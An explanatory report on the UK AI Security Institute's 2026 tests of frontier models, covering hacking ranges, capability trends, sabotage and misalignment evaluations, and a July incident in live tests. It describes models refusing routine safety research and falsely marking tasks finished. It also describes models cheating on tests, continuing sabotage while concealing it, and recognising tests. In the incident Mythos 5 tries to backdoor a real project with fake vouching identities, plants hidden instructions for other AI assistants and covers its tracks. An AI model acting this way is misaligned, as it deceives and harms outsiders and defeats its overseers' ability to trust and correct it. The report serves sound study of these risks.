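Anthropic's lead did not last long. On 30 April AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and did better than Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave GPT-5.5 a score of 3 out of 10. It also reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, double the earlier checkpoint's score, and Cooling Tower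 in 3 of 10. A government that tests one checkpoint of a model may therefore not know how good the next one is, even if the model's name stays the same.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. If a model succeeds three times in ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The difference between 2 and 3 successes out of 10 is therefore almost no evidence that one model is better, and even the rise from 3 to 6 could be partly luck. A much safer conclusion is that models had begun to finish a 20-hour attack that none could finish before.

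### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It has no security staff watching for intruders, lacks defensive tools that real networks often have, and does not penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker has to obtain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own once it had access, and that the tests could not establish whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

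The Last Ones also differed from a real network because its designers had built in a route to full control. A model that kept looking would eventually find something, but an attacker on a real network has no guarantee that such a route exists.

AISI removed this advantage in Zero Energy, which was meant to be its hardest range and has stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI built it after consulting the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises the country on computer security. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that these two OpenAI models had beaten the range in every run they completed, by finding routes that its designers had not intended. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Kovacs (2026) covered the result the next day in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive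 Its First Round*.

These models also had their safeguards switched off. Even so, the result weakens the objection that models succeed only where a tester has planted an attack route for them. It was reasonable in April to say that they could defeat only weak targets of this kind, but that was no longer true by December.

### Was the model overhyped?

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It distinguished finding a weakness in software from exploiting one, which means working out how to use it to make the software do something it should not. Anthropic had mentioned the two abilities together, and an attacker needs both.

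For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including AISI's, into a single index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI called the jump in exploitation unambiguous. Its review is not fully independent of AISI's work, because AISI's ranges were among the tests that contributed most to the jump.

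The review also helps explain why some people had seen little difference between the two models. Several early comparisons used the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Many also relied on benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that in under three weeks, frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If companies had spent that much searching with older models, they might have found many of the same vulnerabilities.

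There is some evidence that other AI tools would have found the same kinds of faults as Mythos Preview. A start-up called AISLE reported that even small, openly available models could recognise several of the faults Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor fault in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

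A single project that experts had already searched thoroughly is a hard test, and a model might do much better on ordinary software. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding weaknesses, but that earlier models had been too. Its advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which faults were serious. This is still useful, because people have to check whatever a model reports.

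The danger Anthropic described was real. Its claim of a leap was well supported for exploiting vulnerabilities, but much less so for finding them. AISI's tests do little to settle how much better the model is at finding them, because they record whether an attack succeeds, not how well a model searches a large body of real code.

### The longer trend

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* was AISI's first public account of two years of testing, covering more than 30 models. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks. Two years later the best models completed half, and in 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task.

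The report also shows that models had become almost 90% better than human experts at advising on failed laboratory experiments. Between 2023 and 2025, the best success rate on tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet rose from 5% to 60%, although AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. AISI's testers broke through the safeguards of every system they tried. Breaking through the safeguards against biological misuse took ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later, so developers who worked on their safeguards did strengthen them.

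The report omits the models' names and the details of the riskiest tasks, so it is useful for judging the direction of progress but not for comparing companies. AISI also warned that it might be underestimating the models, because it often could not fine-tune them (train them further for a task) and gave them less computing power than it could have.

AISI uses METR's time-horizon method to measure how fast AI models are improving at hacking. Researchers estimate how long a human expert would need for each task. They then fit a curve to a model's success on tasks of different lengths and find the length at which it succeeds at a chosen rate, such as 80%. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. The Trends Report called that figure an upper bound, so the true doubling time could be shorter. In February 2026 AISI revised its estimate to 4.7 months for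 the period since late 2024, and published the new figure in May.

If the trend holds, the time horizon after t months is

T(t) = T0 × 2^(t/d)

where T0 is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time in months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Nine months later, in June 2026, a doubling time of eight months would give 16 × 2^(9/8), or about 35 minutes. A doubling time of 4.7 months would give 16 × 2^(9/4.7), or about 60 minutes. The gap then widens quickly. After two years the slower rate gives just over two hours and the faster rate more than nine.

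AISI stressed that the curve describes the past and is not a forecast. The newest models have exceeded both estimates. AISI's mid-2026 figure for the frontier, with the same token limit, was roughly two hours, twice what the faster rate predicts. That amounts to three doublings in nine months, although a rate based on two data points is very rough. In May, AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

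The task lengths are also uncertain. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks lasted eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the suite was becoming too easy to measure the best models.

Results from two other groups point in the same direction as AISI's, though the exact rates differ. METR's results for software work imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. A Lyptus Research study involving ten professional security experts put the doubling time for hacking at 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

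### Scores rise with the computing budget

A time horizon also depends on how many tokens the tester allows. AISI examined this in March 2026 with Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For example, AISI suggested that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of between five and six points per doubling.

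A tester with a small budget could therefore declare a model safe when it only needed more time to complete the tasks. Even at the 50-million limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average, and none cost as much as $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, which both AISI and a criminal gang could easily afford.

The problem is worst for long tasks and new models. AISI's mid-2026 paper *More compute, more capability* explains that the tokens a task requires rise with the time it would take a person, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have seen only failures.

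Newer models also make better use of a large token budget. At the frontier, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is less reliable because, as of May, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. Testing with a low limit can therefore underestimate both what models can do and how fast they are improving.

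AISI had kept the low limit in its May estimate because, without it, the best models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. A constant limit also allows a fair comparison between old and new models, though it doesn't measure the most a model can do. AISI now tests models at several limits and reports how their scores change.

McFadyen and colleagues tested models on seven benchmarks and found that more computing brought large gains in hacking and mathematics, but scores on a set of medical questions levelled off early, possibly because a model can check whether an attack has worked but gets no such feedback on medical advice.

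### Models cheat in tests

Tests understate a model's ability when its budget is tight, and can overstate it when the model cheats. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not the model intends to deceive. This definition has to be applied carefully in hacking tests, where the task is to break into a system. Attacking the target is part of the task, but attacking the software that runs the test is cheating.

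AISI used another AI model to read the records of its hacking tests and flag attempts to cheat. Every model it examined had tried to cheat without being prompted to. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of its runs (67 out of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The monitoring model may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher. More capable models did not try to cheat more often, and AISI suspects that how a company trains its models matters more.

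Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others probed the test software to see whether it would reveal the answer. In one case the researchers had set up a task wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI acknowledged that it could have worked against less secure systems.

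When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also an unreliable guide, because it often did not mention the cheating. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

AISI's researchers therefore read the records by hand before they publish a result. To the best of their knowledge, no model has cheated to get a score they have reported. This makes it unlikely that cheating explains Mythos Preview's success on The Last Ones, although reviewers may have missed a trick. Reading the records also takes time, which is a problem when companies release models every few weeks. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating significantly affected the results.

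Cheating can also harm people outside the test. In a separate incident that July, AISI's test agents acted against real people and organisations, and the institute paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

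### What government and companies did with the findings

In December 2025 the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) said that AISI's findings inform policy, feed into its daily contact with AI companies and national security agencies, and help developers strengthen safeguards and decide when to release a model. It gave no example of a company delaying or changing a release because of a test. It is also unclear whether AISI influenced the restrictions on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced before AISI published anything about the model.

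The effect on security advice is clearer. In April AISI told organisations to focus on the basics: install updates regularly, control who has access, configure systems securely and keep good logs. It directed them to Cyber Essentials, an NCSC scheme for protecting organisations against common attacks. The NCSC also published advice on using AI models to find vulnerabilities. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how its engineers used frontier models to look for mistakes in the set-up of their own research platform.

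Companies in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview in the same way. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model as good as elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new types of fault. Amazon's cloud business said the model had helped strengthen some of its best-tested code. OpenAI funded its own defensive programme, Daybreak.

Defenders have only a limited time to use such a head start. In July AISI found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

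The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result on the day AISI announced it. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI had changed the risk calculation for all organisations. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours.

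## Testing whether models would undermine safety research

One genuine success in a hacking test proves that a model can break into a system. Finding out whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance is a significantly harder scientific problem, according to AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* (November 2025).

Testers who want to know whether a model tends to misbehave have to give it an opportunity and wait, because ordering it to misbehave would show only that it follows orders. Bad behaviour may be so rare that they never see it. When a model does something odd, they have to work out whether it was sabotage or a mistake. The model may also recognise the test and behave better than usual.

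AISI's main tests of this kind check whether models would sabotage safety research. AI companies increasingly use models as research assistants, including on work meant to make later models safer. A model could undermine this work by weakening a safeguard, slipping a bug into a monitoring tool or poisoning training data, and the next model might be less safe without anyone knowing why. AISI's attacks on safeguards address the separate danger that people will misuse a model.

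### The first study

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) give the full account of the November tests in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside a simulated frontier AI company. A second model, the evaluator, received a description of the scenario, wrote the human user's messages and made up the output of every tool the assistant tried to use. If the assistant refused or mentioned a test, the evaluator could go back to an earlier point and try another approach.

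The researchers built each scenario by making four choices:

- the purpose of the research
- the method, such as writing training data or choosing which monitors should watch a model's traffic
- whether the research would change the assistant itself or a different model
- whether the assistant worked alone or with a user

The researchers chose some purposes to provoke the models, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or changing its values. Others were routine, such as improving a model's mathematics. The researchers counted it as sabotage if a model that objected to the purpose deliberately did the job badly, for instance by recommending a weak monitor. A grading model flagged suspicious cases, and people reviewed some of them.

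Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. Every flagged case that a person checked was a false alarm, usually because the assistant had given a reasonable justification for a poor choice. They could not rule out that some of these were real attempts, but thought it more likely that the models had occasionally misunderstood the task. They do not give the total number of runs, so it is hard to say how rare sabotage would have to be for the tests to miss it.

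Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with the research, Opus 4.1 did so much less often, and GPT-5 hardly ever did. The purpose of the research affected refusals most. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 objected that self-preservation is sometimes legitimate, that they should not take part in their own training, or that people should make such far-reaching changes themselves. The overall refusal rate was no different when the research would change the assistant itself, which is some evidence that the models were not simply protecting themselves. When working alone, they sometimes marked a task as finished without attempting it. After two or three automatic reminders, they sometimes reconsidered and did the work.

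The researchers encountered the same behaviour outside the tests. When one asked Sonnet 4.5 to tidy the formatting of the scenario descriptions for this study, it declined to assist with research involving deception. On another project, Sonnet 4.5 agreed to help only after a researcher wrote a list of questions and answers explaining why the work was important. Opus 4.5 still refused when given the same list.

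An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because people can see it and do the work another way. But a model that often refuses has fewer chances to sabotage anything, so a test that finds no sabotage is less informative.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. As a first measure, Souly and colleagues searched the models' reasoning and answers for any mention of a possible test. Opus 4.5 mentioned one in 12.7% of cases when it answered directly and in 17.1% when it wrote out its reasoning first. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but AISI could not read its full reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it was unaware of being tested.

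The researchers also asked the models directly to tell tests from real work. In one version, the model read two transcripts, one from a test and one from real work, and had to pick the test. In the other, it received a single transcript, presented as its own history, and had to say whether the transcript came from a test. The real-work transcripts came from AISI staff programming with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

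These measurements matter because a harmless model and a harmful one that recognises every test would produce the same results. Adding more scenarios would not help, since the harmful model would recognise those too. Even a model that is not hostile could behave better in tests than elsewhere, if it had learned in training that only certain situations call for extra care.

AISI tried to make its tests more realistic. Its software builds on Petri, a free tool from Anthropic whose basic version sometimes let the evaluator invent suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. The researchers therefore recorded the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers, and copied its tools and the way it manages long conversations. To test the new software, they summarised real tasks from AISI's records and ran them through it. When models had to tell the copies from the originals,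 their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The best of them, Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

The models could still easily distinguish the sabotage scenarios from everyday programming by their higher stakes. Souly and colleagues argue that this awareness may undermine the test less than it seems to. If a company really asked a model to make its successor less inclined to resist shutdown, the model might also suspect a test and so behave as it had in AISI's version. This argument holds only if the real task would look as suspicious as the simulated one. It gets weaker as companies give models more of this work, because a model working with real colleagues and years of real files has less reason to suspect a test.

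### Taking over sabotage in progress

AISI expanded the tests in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published on 27 April 2026, which covered 297 scenarios and four models: Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Each model had to complete a whole task alone. AISI again found no sabotage. The two newest models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused, so they had more opportunities to sabotage than the models in the November study. This makes their results slightly stronger evidence that they would not sabotage the research.

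The new part was a continuation test. Another model wrote realistic records of an assistant sabotaging its research. AISI cut these off at various points and gave them to the model under test as its own work so far. The tested model could then report and fix the problem or continue the sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, while Opus 4.7 never did.

AISI also compared each model's reasoning with its messages to the user. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage and the earlier record included reasoning about it, its reasoning and messages conflicted 65% of the time, with the model reasoning about sabotage but presenting its work as harmless. AISI did not know why this happened so much more often than with the older models.

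Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's safety and abilities, gives figures that match AISI's but does not name the outside tester. It adds that an earlier checkpoint had continued the sabotage in 12% of cases. Anthropic said it was disappointed but believed this was "a fairly narrow weakness" in a model that had otherwise improved.

AISI ran a further round of tests on Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in June. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model also sabotaged nothing when it started a task from scratch. It never refused outright, and partly refused in 7.2% of cases, about half the rate of Mythos Preview. But it continued existing sabotage far more often than any other model. In the table, "concealed" is the share of those continuations in which the model's output conflicted with its reasoning.

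| Model | Continued, April | Concealed, April | Continued, June | Concealed, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 8% | not tested | not tested |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5% | not tested | not tested |
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% | 2% | 68% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | no cases | 1% | 15% |
| Opus 4.8 | not tested | not tested | 1% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | not tested | not tested | 14% | 69% |

The two rounds are not directly comparable, because in June AISI used the released versions of the older models and new methods to make the tests realistic. These changes may be why Mythos Preview's rate fell from 7% to 2%. But every model in the June round took the same tests, and the gap between 14% and 2% is large. The concealment figures for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are much less reliable, because they are based on only the 1% of cases in which those models continued.

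It is unclear how often a model would face such a situation in real work. It could arise if one model inherited a task that another had been sabotaging, or if a small bad decision grew into a larger one. AISI thinks that models which continue sabotage may be more likely to start it elsewhere, but nobody has established this link. The 14% is best read as a vulnerability, because a model might not correct sabotage begun by another copy of itself.

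### How much a clean record proves

Suppose AISI had run each of its 297 scenarios once and the runs were independent. With no sabotage in 297 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs). A company that gave the model 10,000 such tasks might then see about 100 acts of sabotage. More runs would lower the limit, but only for situations like the ones in the test, and would not catch a model that waited until it was confident of escaping detection.

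The calculation is less reassuring because models can often tell tests from real work. In June, AISI tried to make its tests of Mythos 5 more realistic with new methods that used the probabilities the model assigns to particular words, which Anthropic does not normally share. Mythos 5 never mentioned a possible test in the main sabotage scenarios. But when AISI asked it to tell real work from simulated copies of that work, it was right 84% of the time, more often than any earlier model. Opus 4.5 was right 62% of the time in November. The methods changed in between, but AISI was trying to make the copies harder to spot, so models are probably getting better at recognising them faster than AISI can improve the tests.

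A model's silence about testing is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't noticed the test. Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5 also found significant awareness of testing that the model did not always state. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that, for governments, test results alone are "a weaker basis for policy" than many frameworks assume.

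A model can also pass a test for one kind of misconduct and commit another. In July, a month after its clean result on sabotage, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI judged outside the limits of its hacking tests. The June scenarios covered only safety research, so their result did not rule this out.

Anthropic kept the next model in the line, Mythos 5.1, out of British pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, from September, has no section on AISI's sabotage tests. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in hacking evaluations.

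### What changes a model's behaviour

If bad behaviour is rare and hard to interpret, researchers can also change a model's situation and see whether its behaviour changes. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, did this for AISI with 23 models in 11 simulated settings, collecting 628,653 samples. In one setting, the model sorts a chief executive's messages, one of which recommends discontinuing the AI. In another, it filters spam and could discard a security alert about AI. The researchers recorded "unsanctioned" behaviour, meaning actions that broke norms or went against what people intended. They avoided the word "misaligned" because it would imply that they knew the cause.

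They varied 12 features of each situation at random. Six were "strategic", meaning they would matter to a model pursuing its own ends, such as a conflict between its goals and people's, a threat to replace it, or human review of its actions. The other six included the date, irrelevant padding and instructions about how to behave. The researchers then fitted this formula to the results:

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c1 + c2 + … + c12)))

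Here b sets the starting rate for a given model and setting, and each c is the effect of one feature. The formula works with odds, so a feature multiplies the odds of bad behaviour by the same factor whatever the starting rate. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* puts the effect of a goal conflict at a factor of roughly 1.5. A goal conflict would therefore raise a model's rate of misbehaviour from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to about 14%.

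To find out how strategic the behaviour was, the researchers measured how much the formula's fit improved, compared with using no features, when it included only the strategic features (A), only the others (B), and all 12 (C). The strategic share is (A − B + C) / 2C, which equals 1 if the strategic features explain all of the improvement and 0 if they explain none. For most models the share was between 30% and 70%, and the average was slightly over half. AISI acknowledged that a different choice of features could have given a different split.

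When goals and goal conflicts had a large effect, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Telling a model not to do things people would disapprove of also had one of the largest effects, which is useful to anyone deploying a model. But whether the bad behaviour would achieve anything made little difference. A carefully scheming model should behave badly much more often when doing so would achieve something, so this finding counts against the most alarming interpretation, although the researchers had signalled this factor less clearly than the goal conflicts.

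One result shows how hard it is to interpret the models' behaviour. In a scenario about buying computer chips, the user asks the assistant to send an urgent email opposing a decision. The newest Claude models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first. This counted as unsanctioned because time was short. The models could have been obstructing a decision they disliked, or they could equally have been sensibly cautious.

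AISI's public summary makes a stronger claim than the paper. AISI wrote that the results support the view that earlier examples of misbehaviour were partly "genuine misalignment", while Järviniemi and colleagues wrote in the paper that their work gives no direct evidence on whether models are scheming. The paper's position is easier to defend, since the study measured the models' behaviour without explaining it.

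The study's settings were also artificial. The first versions produced almost no bad behaviour, so the researchers altered them until some appeared. If testers adjust a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, and then remove the threat, the misbehaviour will probably decline even if the threat did not cause it, because they selected an unusually bad case. The team reduced this bias by testing each alteration on random combinations of features and random models. That makes comparisons between features more trustworthy, but the overall rates still do not show how often models misbehave in ordinary use. The same is true of simulations that Anthropic (2026) ran that summer with an AISI co-author, in which the researchers deliberately looked for serious misbehaviour in models from six developers.

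### Whether oversight will become harder

In May 2026 AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a broader study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues of how people oversee AI systems. It drew on interviews with 25 experts from companies, governments, universities and non-profits, and concluded that current methods rest on foundations that are likely to erode unless developers act. Most of these methods work well today, according to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* Developers can read a model's reasoning, monitor its actions, test its behaviour and examine its internal activity. The report identifies more than twenty ways these methods could fail.

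The most serious concern is about models' written reasoning, which is currently the most informative thing to monitor. Today's models do much of their thinking in text that people can read, but a new design might let them reason entirely in internal numbers. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant. If they did, AISI's own sabotage tests would be less effective, because nobody could compare a model's reasoning with what it told the user. Models may also learn to control what they write in their reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at this and at completing hidden side tasks, and took these results as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

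Taylor and colleagues think methods that examine a model's internal activity could become a fallback but are not yet mature enough. They want developers to track these properties and report when they change, since some loss of oversight could otherwise go unnoticed. The report's estimates are expert judgements, not measurements. In a summary he posted, also titled *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor (2026) gave his personal view that oversight today is "Not great, not terrible".

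The experts also disagreed about whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave provide any meaningful evidence. AISI separately researches how to contain untrusted models. If developers could reliably block or undo a model's harmful actions, they would need less certainty about its intentions. Some of the experts doubted that containment would be enough. If they are right, developers would need stronger evidence of alignment before release than AISI's sabotage tests can provide.

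## The July 2026 incident in the institute's own tests

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents taking one of AISI's hacking tests acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. The attempts failed, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI had never seen a model deceive people outside a test so clearly without being prompted to.

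### From the first action to the alert

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. According to AISI's *Incident Report* of 4 August, it ran seven models on the two ranges 122 times in all. Each agent had to find a hidden flag. The agents worked on virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, but they had open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had also turned off the developers' misuse filters, as it usually did in hacking tests.

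On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The team running the test began reading the agent's records within minutes. They found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Later that day it cut off all users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the legal news service Out-Law News.

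The agents had already been active for three days when an alert prompted a quick response. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reported that the main attempt lasted 34 hours. The test had no live monitoring, and AISI learned of the problem only because its general monitoring happened to pick up the traffic.

The project Mythos 5 attacked was open source, so anyone could read the code and propose changes, while a maintainer decided what to accept. Malicious code that a maintainer accepts can spread to everyone who uses the software, which is known as a supply-chain attack. Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, submitted its change and used fake accounts to press one of them to approve it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under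 a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

Mythos 5 also sent real people messages and files, some of which contained malicious code. One recipient grew suspicious and opened the code in a purpose-built isolated environment. Elsewhere, the agent left hidden instructions where it expected someone else's AI coding assistant to read and follow them.

In one episode, an agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with any other agent on the same challenge, and explained how to reuse the accounts and materials it had left behind. Later agents found and used them, although AISI had meant the runs to be separate.

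AISI reported the agents' activity to GitHub, which confirmed that some of it had broken the site's terms of service. Together they removed what the agents had left and notified the users involved. AISI acknowledged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because an alert person, rather than a technical barrier, had stopped the agents.

### What the counts can and cannot show

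AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Two of the actions came from one run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine runs must have been of Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The number of actions is a poor measure of how often models misbehave, because a persistent agent adds to the total each time it tries something else. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 16%, about twice the share of runs in which anything went wrong.

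Counting runs is better, though the numbers are small. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the models' rates on this challenge would be about 10% to 36% for Mythos 5 and almost zero to 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models were equally prone, a gap as large as the one in the table would appear only about 2% of the time.

But the runs were not independent, since later agents used what an earlier one had left for them. If, for example, four of the nine Mythos 5 runs went wrong only because of this, five would have gone wrong unaided, and the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be luck. AISI also set up some of the runs incorrectly, and if those runs were split unevenly between the models, the comparison is even less fair.

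The 44 clean runs also do not show that the other five models would never behave this way. By the rule of thumb used above for the sabotage tests, zero in 44 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7% for the five models pooled. The safest conclusion is that Mythos 5's behaviour was not a one-off. As AISI said, the figures do not give a rate for other tasks, let alone for ordinary use with the filters on.

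### Why the agents did it

AISI's basic explanation is that the agents were trying to finish the task. Nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, but deceiving a maintainer looked like a way to get the flag. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", an apt term because the genie grants a wish in a way the person would never have agreed to.

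In a number of runs, AISI's faulty prompt made the task harder than intended by leading the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, as in the earlier attempt on AISI's own evaluation systems. But the faulty prompt cannot be the whole cause, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

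AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid tricking people. It had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

The hardest question is whether Mythos 5 thought its targets were real. During the test it called them "personas", as if AISI had written them into the exercise. If it believed that, the incident was closer to a misunderstanding than to indifference about harming people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI and published their results on 23 October 2026 in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

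The researchers started from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They edited the summary that stood in for the older part of its record, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They tried different numbers of edits from a set of 16. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet connection generated the results of its actions. In separate runs, they stopped and asked the model whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

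With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16 edits, it still attacked every time. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

An honest mistake is therefore a poor explanation for the incident. Mythos 5 could work out the right answer when asked but did not act on it during the task. The last result is still encouraging, because a plain prohibition stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs, even though adding evidence about the maintainer had no effect. This suggests that the lack of such an instruction from AISI mattered a good deal in July. A prohibition might have worked even better in the original prompt, where operators normally put such limits.

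Järviniemi and colleagues also examined how the model argued. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. Every clearly invalid argument they saw favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on.

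A model might also lean towards seeing a simulation simply because it has often met them in training and testing, with no motive involved. The best evidence against this explanation comes from another incident. The AISI case belongs to what Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) called a growing string of disclosures, including an OpenAI incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests that were meant to have no internet access. One of those four involved Mythos 5, and Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same computer output without the preceding task. The fresh copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. A general habit of seeing simulations would have affected them too, so pursuing the task probably distorted the model's judgement.

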